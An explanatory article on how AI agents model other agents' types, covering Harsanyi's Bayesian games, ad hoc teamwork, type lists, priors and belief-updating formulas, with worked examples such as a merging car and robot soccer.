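# Misjudging another agent's type: consequences for AI cooperation and safety

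## Agent types and the ways to misjudge them

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent's *type* is a complete description of how that agent chooses its actions, including its goals where these matter. An agent can be a person, a robot or a piece of software. A system that acts alongside unfamiliar agents can rarely wait to learn their habits from scratch, so it guesses their types. For example, a self-driving car may guess that the driver in the next lane is patient or pushy, predict what such a driver would do, and plan its own move around that prediction. This is fast and works well when the guess is right, but when it is wrong, the car may choose a move that would suit the driver it assumed and not the actual one.

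### Harsanyi's types

The idea of an agent's type comes from economics. Until the 1960s, game theorists mostly studied games in which every player knows the rules, including what each outcome is worth to the other players. People in real markets and wars seldom know this much. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) set out to analyze games in which players lack this information about each other. He illustrated the difficulty with two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial reserves.

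Firm 1's best price depends on what it thinks firm 2's costs are. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since that belief will affect firm 2's price. The next layer is what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end. Each layer is a probability distribution over the distributions in the layer below. Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

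Harsanyi's solution was to imagine a lottery that takes place before the game starts. Each firm has an imaginary population of possible firms, which differ in their costs, reserves and information about the rival, and the lottery draws one firm from each population. A firm's type is the set of characteristics it draws. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. This stops the regress, because a firm can use those odds and its own type to work out how likely each type of rival is and what each of those rivals would conclude about it. The firms are then in much the same position as card players who know the deck and their own hand, and game theorists already had experience analyzing games of that kind.

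A Harsanyi type therefore holds more than preferences. It covers what the player wants and also what the player believes about everyone else.

The trick works only if everyone agrees on the odds. Economists call this the *common prior assumption*. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) defines it to mean that every agent's beliefs come from updating the same prior, which is what an agent believes before it receives any information of its own. In Lipman's example without a common prior, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. The owner puts probability 2/3 on the low value, a potential buyer puts only 1/3 on it, and neither has private information. The owner therefore values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3, so both would willingly trade at 3/2, and each knows that the other would. This can never happen between two risk-neutral people who share a prior. Any difference between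 their beliefs must come from private information, and one person's willingness to trade is a clue to what that information is.

The common prior assumption is therefore restrictive, because it rules out plain disagreement. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have their own utility function but in practice not their own prior. Harsanyi's contemporaries had a related worry. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, report from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten that the early controversy centred on the assumption that players know the true distribution of types in advance.

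### Ad hoc teamwork

AI researchers kept the types but dropped the common prior, and a pick-up game of robot soccer shows most clearly why. Teams at RoboCup, an international robotics competition, normally arrive with shared communication protocols and agreed positions. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues proposed combining robots from different laboratories into one team, with no prior coordination among their programmers. A good robot would become the goalkeeper if it noticed that its team had none, and it would go for the ball more often if its teammates were weaker.

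*Ad hoc teamwork* is the general problem of cooperating with partners one has not trained with or agreed a plan with. Stone and colleagues suggested comparing two candidates by having each replace a randomly chosen member of a team that can do the task, then recording the team's score. This is repeated over many teams and tasks, and the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

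*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives three assumptions that characterise the field. The agent has had no opportunity to coordinate with its teammates in advance. It cannot directly change their behaviour, though its actions may influence them. The agent and its teammates share an objective, though some may also have private incentives, such as a football striker's bonus for scoring.

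A common prior is hard to justify when agents have not coordinated in advance. It requires everybody to know the population that agents are drawn from, but nobody knows all the robots that might turn up, some of which other people have yet to build. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) define the problem so that the agent does not know which types the others could have, and therefore cannot know how likely each type is. The agent works from a *type list* supplied by its designers, which is the set of types it considers possible for another agent.

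The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that every player in a Bayesian game chooses optimally given its beliefs, so preferences and beliefs are enough to predict behaviour. People do not always choose optimally, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, with Crandall, drop this second convention too and put the behaviour itself into the type. They treat a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action the agent could take next. The other agent does not have to be rational or hold any beliefs about types.

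In Harsanyi's lottery, the true type always comes from the known population, so a player can guess badly but can never meet a type it had not allowed for. (Strictly, this is a separate assumption, which Lipman calls nondelusion; most models with a common prior include it.) In ad hoc teamwork, the list of types is somebody's guess, so it may omit a newcomer's true type. *Type-based methods*, which assign probabilities to the types on such a list and use them to plan, generally treat every newcomer as one of the listed types.

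These methods start from a prior over the listed types and use Bayes' rule to turn it into a *posterior*, the belief after observing behaviour. The agent multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that an agent of that type would take the observed action, then rescales the beliefs to sum to one. Suppose a robot thinks a teammate is equally likely to be a forward or a goalkeeper, and expects a forward to run upfield nine times in ten and a goalkeeper one time in ten. Seeing the teammate run upfield once raises its belief in "forward" from 50% to 90%.

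The robot then has to choose a plan. A *best response* is the plan that scores highest if the other agent behaves as assumed. If the robot thinks several types are possible, it scores each plan against each type and averages the scores, giving more weight to the likelier types. A *maximin plan* is the plan whose worst outcome, over everything the other agent might do, is best. Choosing it requires no beliefs about the other agent's type. If the robot is nearly certain that its teammate is a goalkeeper, its best response is to leave the goal and attack. The maximin plan is probably to stay in front of the goal, which avoids the worst outcome, an empty net, but wastes a player whenever the teammate really is a goalkeeper.

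### Four errors

The simplest error is *misidentification*, in which the observer's list of possible types includes the true one but the observer puts most of its belief in another. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving the bulky objects to it. The person may have decided that this is a sensible division of labour, or they may be unable to lift the objects. A robot that considers both explanations can easily settle on the wrong one, because both predict the behaviour it has seen so far. Their predictions differ when the robot is busy elsewhere and a box has to be moved. Harsanyi argued that, in game theory, an action someone cannot take is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that they never take it. The robot therefore needs to know whether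 this person never carries boxes or merely prefers not to, and it can't learn that by watching them while it is free to do the carrying itself.

With an *unlisted type*, no entry on the agent's list describes the true type, so the agent cannot identify it correctly. Differences in goals are easy to leave off the list. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, note that the vast majority of research on ad hoc teamwork gives every agent the same reward function. They modified an existing foraging game, in which some items take two agents to collect, so that agents may want different kinds of fruit. If an agent in this game lists only fast and slow apple-pickers but its partner wants plums, the agent may wait beside a large apple for help that never comes. Taylor-Davies and colleagues call this kind of failure over-collaborative, and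 the reverse, ignoring a joint goal that the partner does share, under-collaborative. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem, because rescaling always divides all of the agent's belief among the listed types, so some apple-picker comes out as most probable however badly all of them fit.

A type can also *change during the interaction*. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had visitors to a science exhibition play repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors against their program. A visitor might favour one simple pattern for a while, then switch to another. An agent that gives old and new rounds equal weight would keep playing against the old pattern after the switch. Their program reweighted its evidence over time to recognise such switches quickly, and it won significantly more often than the visitors.

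Whether a shift in behaviour counts as a change of type depends on how the designers wrote the list of types. A type takes the whole history as input, so a person who learns steadily from round to round can be one fixed type if the list includes that learner. Problems arise when the list holds only simple patterns and the agent assumes that the one it has recognised will last.

Finally, an agent may *imitate another type*. One of Harsanyi's firms could have low costs but price like a high-cost firm for a year, until its rival has sunk money into a market where it cannot compete. The rival observes the prices accurately and may apply Bayes' rule without error, but the other firm chose those prices to mislead it. The second part of Harsanyi's work already includes a numerical example of how to exploit an opponent's erroneous beliefs. An agent may also influence another's beliefs without hostile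 intent. At the same exhibition, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's program also played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The program manipulated the visitors' beliefs in a way that led both sides to cooperate.

### A merging car

How much any of these errors matters depends on the payoffs. For example, a car can either wait or merge ahead of another car. Waiting scores 0, while merging scores +1 if the other driver yields and −20 if the other driver does not.

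Write *p* for the chance that the other driver yields. The average score from merging is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−20) = 21*p* − 20.

This beats the payoff of 0 from waiting only if *p* is greater than 20/21, or about 0.952, which means more than twenty successful merges for every failed one.

The car's type list contains only a courteous driver, who yields 98% of the time, and an assertive driver, who yields 30% of the time. The driver actually in the other lane yields 85% of the time.

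| Driver | On the list? | Chance of yielding | Average score from merging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | Yes | 98% | +0.58 | Merge |
| Assertive | Yes | 30% | −13.70 | Wait |
| Real driver | No | 85% | −2.15 | Wait |

The real driver is of a fairly ordinary type that isn't listed. Anyone who watched this driver for a while and had to pick one of the two labels would pick "courteous", which is a fair everyday description. But the real driver's 85% is below the threshold, while the courteous type's 98% is above it. A car that plans for the courteous type calculates an expected gain of 0.58 per merge but loses 2.15 on average.

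Misidentifying the other driver would be worse here. If the car mistook an assertive driver for a courteous one, it would lose an average of 13.70 on each merge. When it waits for a courteous driver it takes to be assertive, it misses out on a gain of only 0.58.

The maximin plan is to wait, because the worst outcome of waiting is 0 and the worst outcome of merging is −20. Waiting protects the car against both the real driver and the assertive driver, without the car having to know which it has met. But the car then never merges ahead of anyone, so it gives up that 0.58 every time the other driver really is courteous.

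## Listing the possible types and setting starting beliefs

The merging car considered only two kinds of driver because its designers had listed only two. Designers can write the list by hand, learn it from past partners, have a program generate it, or train a neural network to sort behaviour into groups. They must also choose a prior, the starting probability of each listed type.

### Expert rules and past partners

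A list that experts write by hand needs no data, and anyone can read and correct it. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, used four handwritten types for the pursuit game, in which four predators on a grid try to trap a prey. The types ranged from greedy predators to ones that take their teammates into account. An agent with this list replaced one predator in teams that students had programmed for a class assignment. Although the students' programs were not on the list, the teams caught the prey 13.36 times per 500 steps with the agent, compared with 9.97 times with the student's own predator. An agent given its teammates' actual program did even better.

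A rough list of types can be good enough, at least in this game. Predators that all chase the same prey have a lot in common, and a wrong prediction usually wastes only a few steps, whereas the merging car had much less room for error.

Hand-written lists of types take experts time to write, and they probably leave out people who are inconsistent or bad at the task, because a sensible strategy is easier to describe than a muddled one. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model picks the teammate's type by comparing a summary of its behaviour, such as how often it takes each action, with a written rubric of types. The agent then uses a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained for that type. It still can't respond well to a type that has no trained policy.

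Barrett and colleagues' algorithm, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), can also build its list of possible types from experience. In the pursuit game, it observed each past team for 50,000 steps and learned to predict a predator's next move from the positions of the other agents and the predator's last two moves. The students had written 29 teams. When the agent had models of 28 and met the 29th, it did better than the student's own predator would have, but worse than when its list included the current team. Combining the old data with 100 steps of observing the new team closed part of the gap.

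Robot soccer was too complex for this kind of move-by-move planning, so Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, had PLASTIC learn a complete policy for each of seven past teams, using 100,000 short attacking plays per team. When the agent joined a new team, it judged which past team the new one most resembled and used the policy for that team. It soon scored about as often as an agent that knew the right policy from the start. An agent that tried out policies and counted goals learned far more slowly. Goals are noisy evidence and come only at the end of a play, while PLASTIC could learn from every movement.

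However, the soccer test drew each new team from the same seven. The teammates were "unknown" only in that nobody told the agent which team it had joined, so the experiment provides little evidence about unlisted types. The student teams provide better evidence.

Learning types from past partners takes a lot of data, and a list of types built this way leaves out anyone who behaves differently from those partners. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) explicitly set aside entirely new teammates. They trained a neural network to recognise known teams and tasks from the agent's own partial view of a grid, without access to its teammates' actions. One version performed nearly as well as an original team member in 10 of 12 experiments, and the other did so in 11. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), an agent combines expert rules with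 a learned model of each teammate, which it revises as it watches them. Its plans still sometimes relied on a teammate to do a step that the teammate never did.

### Generated and learned types

If there are no experts and no past partners, a program can generate types from the rules of the game. Albrecht and colleagues used three generators. The first produces "leaders", which play their part in a fixed sequence of moves and punish anyone who departs from it, "followers", which do not punish, and "trigger" agents, which never forgive. The other two evolve small decision trees and neural networks, respectively, over many generations, keeping those that score well and differ from the rest.

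This takes little effort, but each generator can only produce certain behaviour. The decision trees use the other player's last three moves, and the networks use the last two moves of both players. Neither can represent an example opponent from *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), which cooperates only if the other side has cooperated for four rounds in a row. Selecting for high scores also removes players that blunder.

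In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) generate teammates during training instead of fixing a set beforehand. Their generator searches for teammates with whom the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below what the best possible partner would score with them. Maximizing regret alone tends to produce saboteurs that nobody could work with. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the generator for teammates who can do well with a suitable partner, and argue that incompetent ones are unlikely in practice. That may be true of other companies' robots, but it is less plausible for people, who get tired and misunderstand instructions.

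Neural networks can also find types in recorded behaviour without anyone naming them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) does this for a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. One network compresses a stretch of play into a short list of numbers, and a second network uses the list to predict the player's next actions. A standard clustering method then sorts these lists into groups and chooses how many groups to use. Each group becomes a type, and the agent trains with artificial partners generated from each group. During a game, the agent checks which group best predicts its partner's actions.

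The recordings came only from artificial agents, yet the resulting agent outperformed earlier methods with human partners too. The method needs a large and varied population of agents to record, and it produces types that a designer cannot interpret directly. Any behaviour missing from the population will also be missing from the list of types, and rare behaviour may be placed in a larger group that it only loosely resembles.

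### Type confounding

Grouping has another risk, which remains even when the agent identifies the type correctly. Every type covers individuals who differ somewhat, and a policy for that type depends on which of them the agent happened to meet in training. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, call this *type confounding*. They illustrate it with the recovery rates from an older medical study of two treatments for kidney stones:

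| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery does better than closed surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. This is because three quarters of the open operations were on large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of the closed ones. When Xing and colleagues ran a standard trial-and-error learning method on these data, with "kidney-stone patient" as a single type, it rated closed surgery higher, even though that was the worse choice for both groups. A soccer robot could make the same mistake if it practised passing mostly with weak teammates and dribbling mostly with strong ones.

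Collecting more data does not help if the agent collects it in the same way. Ten times as many patients, with the same split between treatments, would give the same percentages. Xing and colleagues also tested this in a pursuit game where one policy was best with every teammate. When they changed how often the agent met each teammate in training, existing methods switched to worse policies. Letting the agent watch its teammate for longer made these methods choose correctly about 10% more often, but they were still about 40% behind the corrected method.

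Xing and colleagues weight each result by how often the agent used that policy across the whole type, divided by how often it used the policy with that particular kind of individual. Half of all the patients had open surgery, but only 87 of the 357 with small stones did, so each of those 87 results counts about 2.05 times. Each result from open surgery on a large stone counts about 0.65 times. The corrected recovery rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals. The calculation requires a record of the size of the stones. Xing and colleagues assume that the agent can tell individuals apart and that no other hidden difference affects both the choice of policy and the result.

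### Why the prior matters

An agent that has some history with a partner can base its prior on that history. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language-model agent in Overcooked. The types are skills from a fixed library, and the agent tries to infer which one its partner is currently using. Each skill's prior is proportional to one plus the number of times the partner seems to have completed it. If there are four skills and the partner has apparently chopped vegetables three times and done nothing else, chopping starts at 4/7 and each other skill at 1/7. Because the agent infers these counts itself, an early misreading makes the same misreading more likely next time.

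An agent that meets a stranger has no past behavior to base its beliefs on, so the natural choice is to give every type the same probability. This seems harmless if the agent learns quickly, and Albrecht and colleagues tested whether it is. They used all 78 distinct games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

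The agent always had a list of ten types that included the true one. Its opponent was either one of the generated types or one of two simple learners, which predicted the agent's next move from its past moves. The experiment compared ten priors:

- One gave all types equal probability, and another put nearly all of it on a random half of them.
- Four favoured types that would lead to good scores if the agent played its best against them. "Good" meant high for the agent, high for the opponent, a high sum or a high product. These priors raised the scores to the tenth power, so a type with a 10% higher score got about 2.6 times the probability.
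- Four came from tables of what each wrong guess would cost.

The agent often learned the true type in 3 to 5 rounds, and usually in under 20. Yet the prior still changed the agent's long-run payoffs in games of up to 10,000 rounds, because different priors led to different opening moves and the opponent reacted to them.

A wrong prior can do lasting harm in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player scores 4 for betraying a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both betray and 1 for being betrayed. The opponent is a trigger agent, which cooperates until it is first betrayed and never cooperates again. An agent whose prior favours pushovers betrays it in the first round and scores 4. The agent may recognise its mistake by the fifth round, but it can score no more than 2 in any round after the first. After 100 rounds it has at most 202 points, while steady cooperation would have earned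 300.

Against a more forgiving opponent, looking further ahead can undo the damage. One opponent in *E-HBA* cooperates only after the agent has cooperated for four rounds in a row. Once the agent knows this, it can cooperate for four rounds, earning 1 point per round, and then earn 3 per round. This beats mutual betrayal only over eight rounds or more, so an agent that plans three rounds ahead will never try it. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it will cooperate regardless of what its prior led it to do at first.

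Looking further ahead can also make the prior matter more. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether it faces this opponent or one that always betrays. If it plans three rounds ahead, betrayal looks best against both, so its prior doesn't affect its first move. If it plans twenty rounds ahead, opening with cooperation gains 13 points against the first opponent and loses 5 against the second. It will cooperate if it thinks the probability of facing the first opponent is above 5/18 (about 28%), and betray otherwise. If it betrays, it never finds out which opponent it faced, because both respond to betrayal with betrayal.

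Albrecht and colleagues saw both effects throughout their experiments. Planning far enough ahead to remove the prior's influence is often impractical, because each extra round in these games multiplies the number of possible continuations by four.

Some of the priors also had consistent effects. The one that favoured types profitable for the agent tended to raise the agent's payoffs, and the one that favoured types profitable for the opponent tended to raise the opponent's payoffs, the total payoff and the fairness of the split. The random prior made no consistent difference. Each prior in effect committed the agent to an opening that would do well against a certain kind of player, but gave no evidence that the opponent was that kind. The agent could start with a wrong belief without serious harm because the true type was always on its list. It would not have this protection against an unlisted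 type.

### Choosing a prior from a loss table

The remaining priors in the experiment are calculated from a loss table. Each cell is the best score the agent could get against the true type minus the score it would get from a plan made for another type. The merging car faces two types of driver and has two plans. Merging averages +0.58 with a courteous driver and −13.70 with an assertive one, and waiting scores 0.

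| True type | Loss if the car plans for "courteous" and merges | Loss if the car plans for "assertive" and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 0 | 0.58 |
| Assertive | 13.70 | 0 |

Now suppose the car picks a type at random according to its prior, then plans as if that type were certain. Write *q* for the prior probability of "courteous". The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × 0.58 if the driver is really courteous, and *q* × 13.70 if the driver is really assertive. Raising *q* lowers the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

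0.58 × (1 − *q*) = 13.70 × *q*, which gives *q* = 0.58 / 14.28 ≈ 0.041.

The car should start with about 4% on "courteous" and 96% on "assertive". Its expected loss is then about 0.56 whichever driver it meets. With equal probabilities, its expected loss against an assertive driver would be 6.85. For longer lists, a computer can solve the same problem by linear programming, a method for finding the best value under linear constraints. Ten types need a table of 100 cells. Albrecht and colleagues also required every type to have some probability, so that the prior could not rule any out.

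The calculation assumes that the agent picks one type at random, but a type-based agent averages over all the types and allows for how its beliefs will change as it learns more. With 4% on "courteous", a car that did this would wait every time, and its worst expected loss would be 0.58 instead of 0.56. Albrecht and colleagues consider the simplification reasonable in many cases, and the priors they computed this way performed much like the simpler ones based on scores.

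The method also doesn't account for how common each type is. If 99 drivers in 100 were courteous, merging straight away would gain about 0.44 on average, but the car would still start out only 4% sure that the driver is courteous, so it would wait. Merging is worthwhile only once the car is about 96% sure. If it starts from equal probabilities, it reaches that level after seeing the driver yield to three other cars in a row, compared with six if it starts from 4%.

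That delay gives some protection against the unlisted driver, who yields 85% of the time. The chance that this driver yields three times in a row is 61%, and the chance of six in a row is 38%.

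## Updating beliefs from observed behaviour

### The product formula

A robot that sees its teammate run upfield once can update its belief with a single use of Bayes' rule. To use a longer history, most type-based methods repeat that step for every action they observe. Each type gets a weight:

weight = prior × P(action 1) × P(action 2) × … × P(action *t*)

Here P(action 1) is the probability that an agent of this type would have taken the first observed action, and so on. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the posterior, which Albrecht and colleagues call the *product posterior*.

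The main reason to trust Bayesian updating is a result from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They studied players who repeat the same game forever and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others really use, the player's predictions become accurate in the long run. With a list of types, this condition holds if the partner has one fixed type and that type is on the list with a prior above zero. Albrecht and colleagues extended the result to games in which the situation changes from round to round, as when players move around a grid, by treating the environment as another player whose moves are the changes.

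The result holds because the agent can't keep making bad forecasts. If it starts with ten equally likely types, its forecast is an average of ten forecasts, one of which is correct. It therefore gives any sequence of actions at least a tenth of the probability that the correct forecast gives it. Rounds in which the agent's forecast is clearly off tend to shrink the ratio of the first probability to the second. Since this ratio can't fall below a tenth, such rounds must become rare. A smaller prior on the true type lowers this bound and allows more mistakes, but only a prior of zero removes the bound.

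An agent can predict well without knowing its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two types that both cooperate if the agent cooperated in the previous round. After a betrayal, one starts to punish with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5, and once either has started, it betrays forever. If the agent always cooperates, both types cooperate in every round, so the agent's predictions are always right but its belief stays at 50% for each type however long the game lasts.

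Betraying the partner gives the agent only a little evidence about the partner's type. If punishment starts immediately, the agent's belief that the partner is the quicker punisher rises from 1/2 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 5/6. The belief then stays at 5/6, because both types always betray from then on.

Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee covers what the agent will see if it carries on as planned, but not how the partner would respond to something new. An agent that has cooperated for a thousand rounds still doesn't know whether a single betrayal has a 10% or a 50% chance of bringing permanent punishment.

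### Partners who switch types

The guarantee also assumes that the partner's type is fixed. Suppose instead that the partner picks one of two types at random in each round. Type A always takes action A, and type B always takes action B. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types. Both weights are then zero, and the posterior is undefined because normalising it means dividing zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues point out in *E-HBA* that an agent with an undefined posterior would play at random.

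Adding a little noise to the types removes the zero probabilities, but the agent can still become confident in a wrong type. Suppose each type takes its usual action 99% of the time. Each A then multiplies the odds in favour of type A by 99, and each B divides them by 99. If the partner chooses A in 53 of 100 rounds, the six extra A's multiply the odds by 99⁶, or nearly a trillion. The agent is now 99% sure that the next action will be A, even though the partner is in effect tossing a coin.

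Albrecht and colleagues also consider a *sum posterior*, which adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

weight = prior × [P(action 1) + P(action 2) + … + P(action *t*)]

An action that a type would never take now adds nothing to that type's weight, but it doesn't erase the weight the type gained in other rounds. With the coin-tossing partner, each type gains a point in about half the rounds, so the belief settles at the correct value of 50% for each type.

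Adding the probabilities that each type assigns to the observed actions can give the wrong belief when the partner's type is fixed. Suppose one listed type always takes action A, the other takes A or B with equal probability, and the partner is the first type. Every round adds 1 to the true type's total and 1/2 to the other's. With equal priors, the agent's belief is 2/3 and 1/3 after one round and stays there even after a million rounds, when it should approach 1 and 0. The agent therefore keeps assigning a probability of 1/6 to action B, which the partner never takes. With the product formula, the odds for the true type would double every round and pass 1,000 to 1 after ten rounds.

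The prior also permanently affects the agent's belief. If the agent initially assigns 90% probability to type A and 10% to type B, and the partner switches evenly between them, both totals grow at the same rate and the probabilities stay near 90% and 10%.

With equal priors, the sum formula reaches the right answer in the long run if two quantities fall to zero. The *average overlap* measures how far the listed types would have taken the same actions, and the *average stochasticity* measures how random their choices are. In the example that ends at 2/3 and 1/3, these are 0.75 and 0.5. Albrecht and colleagues argue that types with a constantly high overlap are close to duplicates, which designers should avoid listing anyway. They add that learning agents usually experiment at random early on and then become more predictable.

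That defence doesn't help the merging car, because drivers of both types choose randomly and can make the same choices. Courteous drivers yield 98% of the time and assertive drivers 30%. Even if the car watched a courteous driver forever, the sum formula would leave it only 76% sure that the driver is courteous. It would then expect the driver to yield about 81% of the time, which is too low for the car ever to merge.

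Both formulas compute beliefs about each partner separately, which leads to errors when partners' types depend on each other. Robot soccer can illustrate an example from Albrecht and colleagues. Two teammates swap roles at random, but exactly one of them always guards the goal. Each is the goalkeeper half the time, so an agent that judges them separately assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of roles, including the one that leaves the goal empty.

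Their *correlated posterior* holds a belief for each combination of types. For each round, the agent multiplies the probabilities of the teammates' actions under a given combination, then adds these products over the rounds. It learns that two combinations each have probability 1/2 and the other two never happen. The conditions on overlap and randomness are the same as for the sum formula.

The correlated formula takes more computation. With five partners and ten possible types for each, separate beliefs take 50 numbers, while beliefs about combinations of types take 100,000. The agent can save time by working out each partner's action probabilities once and reusing them, but it still has to store and update all the combinations.

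Another option is to keep the product formula and add a type to the list that represents the switching. A partner who tosses a coin between types A and B behaves exactly like one fixed type that takes each action half the time. The product formula works again if the list includes that type. The trillion-to-one error arose because the list lacked it.

### Seeing only part of the action

All three formulas require the agent to see what its partners do. A robot with a limited view may see only some of the results. In principle it can still use Bayes' rule by considering every state the world might be in and adding up the probabilities. Earlier methods that did this could handle only small problems, with up to about 4,800 states, and computing the policies to go with them could take 12 hours.

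Ribeiro and colleagues' RecBayes replaces this calculation with a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The agent first practises with every known combination of team and task, learning a policy for each and recording its own actions and observations. The network then trains on these recordings. In a new game, the network outputs a probability for every combination after each step, and the agent mixes its stored policies in those proportions.

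They tested this in a foraging game and a predator-prey game on grids of up to 10 by 10 squares, with close to a million states. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 patch around itself. Teams differed in strategy, such as whether members took their teammates into account, and tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach a target.

The network eventually identified all the teams and tasks correctly, and it recognised tasks more easily than teams. Yet the three results that fell short of near-optimal play all came from experiments where only the task was unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the task harms performance more than uncertainty about the team. This makes sense if an agent on the wrong side of a target gets in a teammate's way, while a policy meant for a different team is often still useful.

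"Near-optimal" is a generous label here, though. It means a score of at least 0.90 on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an original team member gets 1. Random agents are so slow that even a large delay barely lowers the score:

| Experiment with an unknown task | Original member | RecBayes (two versions) | Random agent | RecBayes scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 grid | 6.87 steps | 13.02 and 15.35 steps | 222.60 steps | 0.97 and 0.96 |
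| Predator-prey, 10 × 10 grid | 12.11 steps | 78.65 and 59.38 steps | 457.65 steps | 0.85 and 0.89 |

In the foraging game, RecBayes took about twice as long as the original team member but still counted as near-optimal. It did much better when only the team was unknown. In that setting, both versions of RecBayes finished the smaller predator-prey grid in under 11 steps, compared with 16.69 for the original member.

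### When both sides are learning

Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee requires the agent's prior to give the partner's true behaviour some probability, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. If the partner follows a fixed routine, designers can try to meet this condition by listing more candidate types. This is harder if the partner is also learning and choosing best responses, because its behaviour then depends on its beliefs about the agent.

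Some short lists of strategies include the players' best responses whatever their priors. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of Kalai and Lehrer's from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players consider only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player betrays, and then betray forever. A player who expects a betrayal in round 50 does best to betray in round 49, and that strategy is also on the list.

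Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games, if players optimise against sufficiently varied beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this by showing that for a large class of games, no beliefs allow players to learn to predict every strategy in a varied set that includes their own best responses.

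The game of matching pennies shows why. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann's best response to her beliefs is a strategy *s* that picks her coin from the history without randomness, and that *s* is on Bob's list. If the lists are varied enough to include simple variations on each strategy, Ann's list includes a Bob who works out what *s* will show and shows the opposite. Against this Bob, *s* loses every round. But if Ann could learn to predict him, her best response would be to match him and win. So either *s* isn't her best response, or her list includes someone she can't learn to predict.

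Randomising mostly does not avoid the problem under Nachbar's conditions. They require that, for every randomised strategy on the list, the list also includes a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomised one takes reasonably often.

When two competing learners both optimise, each may well do something the other has ruled out, so a missing type isn't necessarily an oversight by the designers.

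Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that to reach an equilibrium, players only have to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list, as Nachbar requires. This weaker requirement can hold in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. Coordination games matter more for teamwork because, unlike Ann and Bob, two people trying to meet in a crowded station want to be easy to predict.

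*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) bases a more general answer on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to do, even if the program itself consults the oracle. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then output the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers heads or tails at random with equal probability. The program is then equally likely to output either, and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, two players can reason about each other without simulating each other forever.

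Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they completed the solution. Their class of strategies contains every strategy a computer could carry out and the best responses to beliefs over that class. Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart.

In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with equal probability. If the players don't know the game either, they can still approach an equilibrium through *Thompson sampling*, in which a player repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and follows the best plan for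 it for a while.

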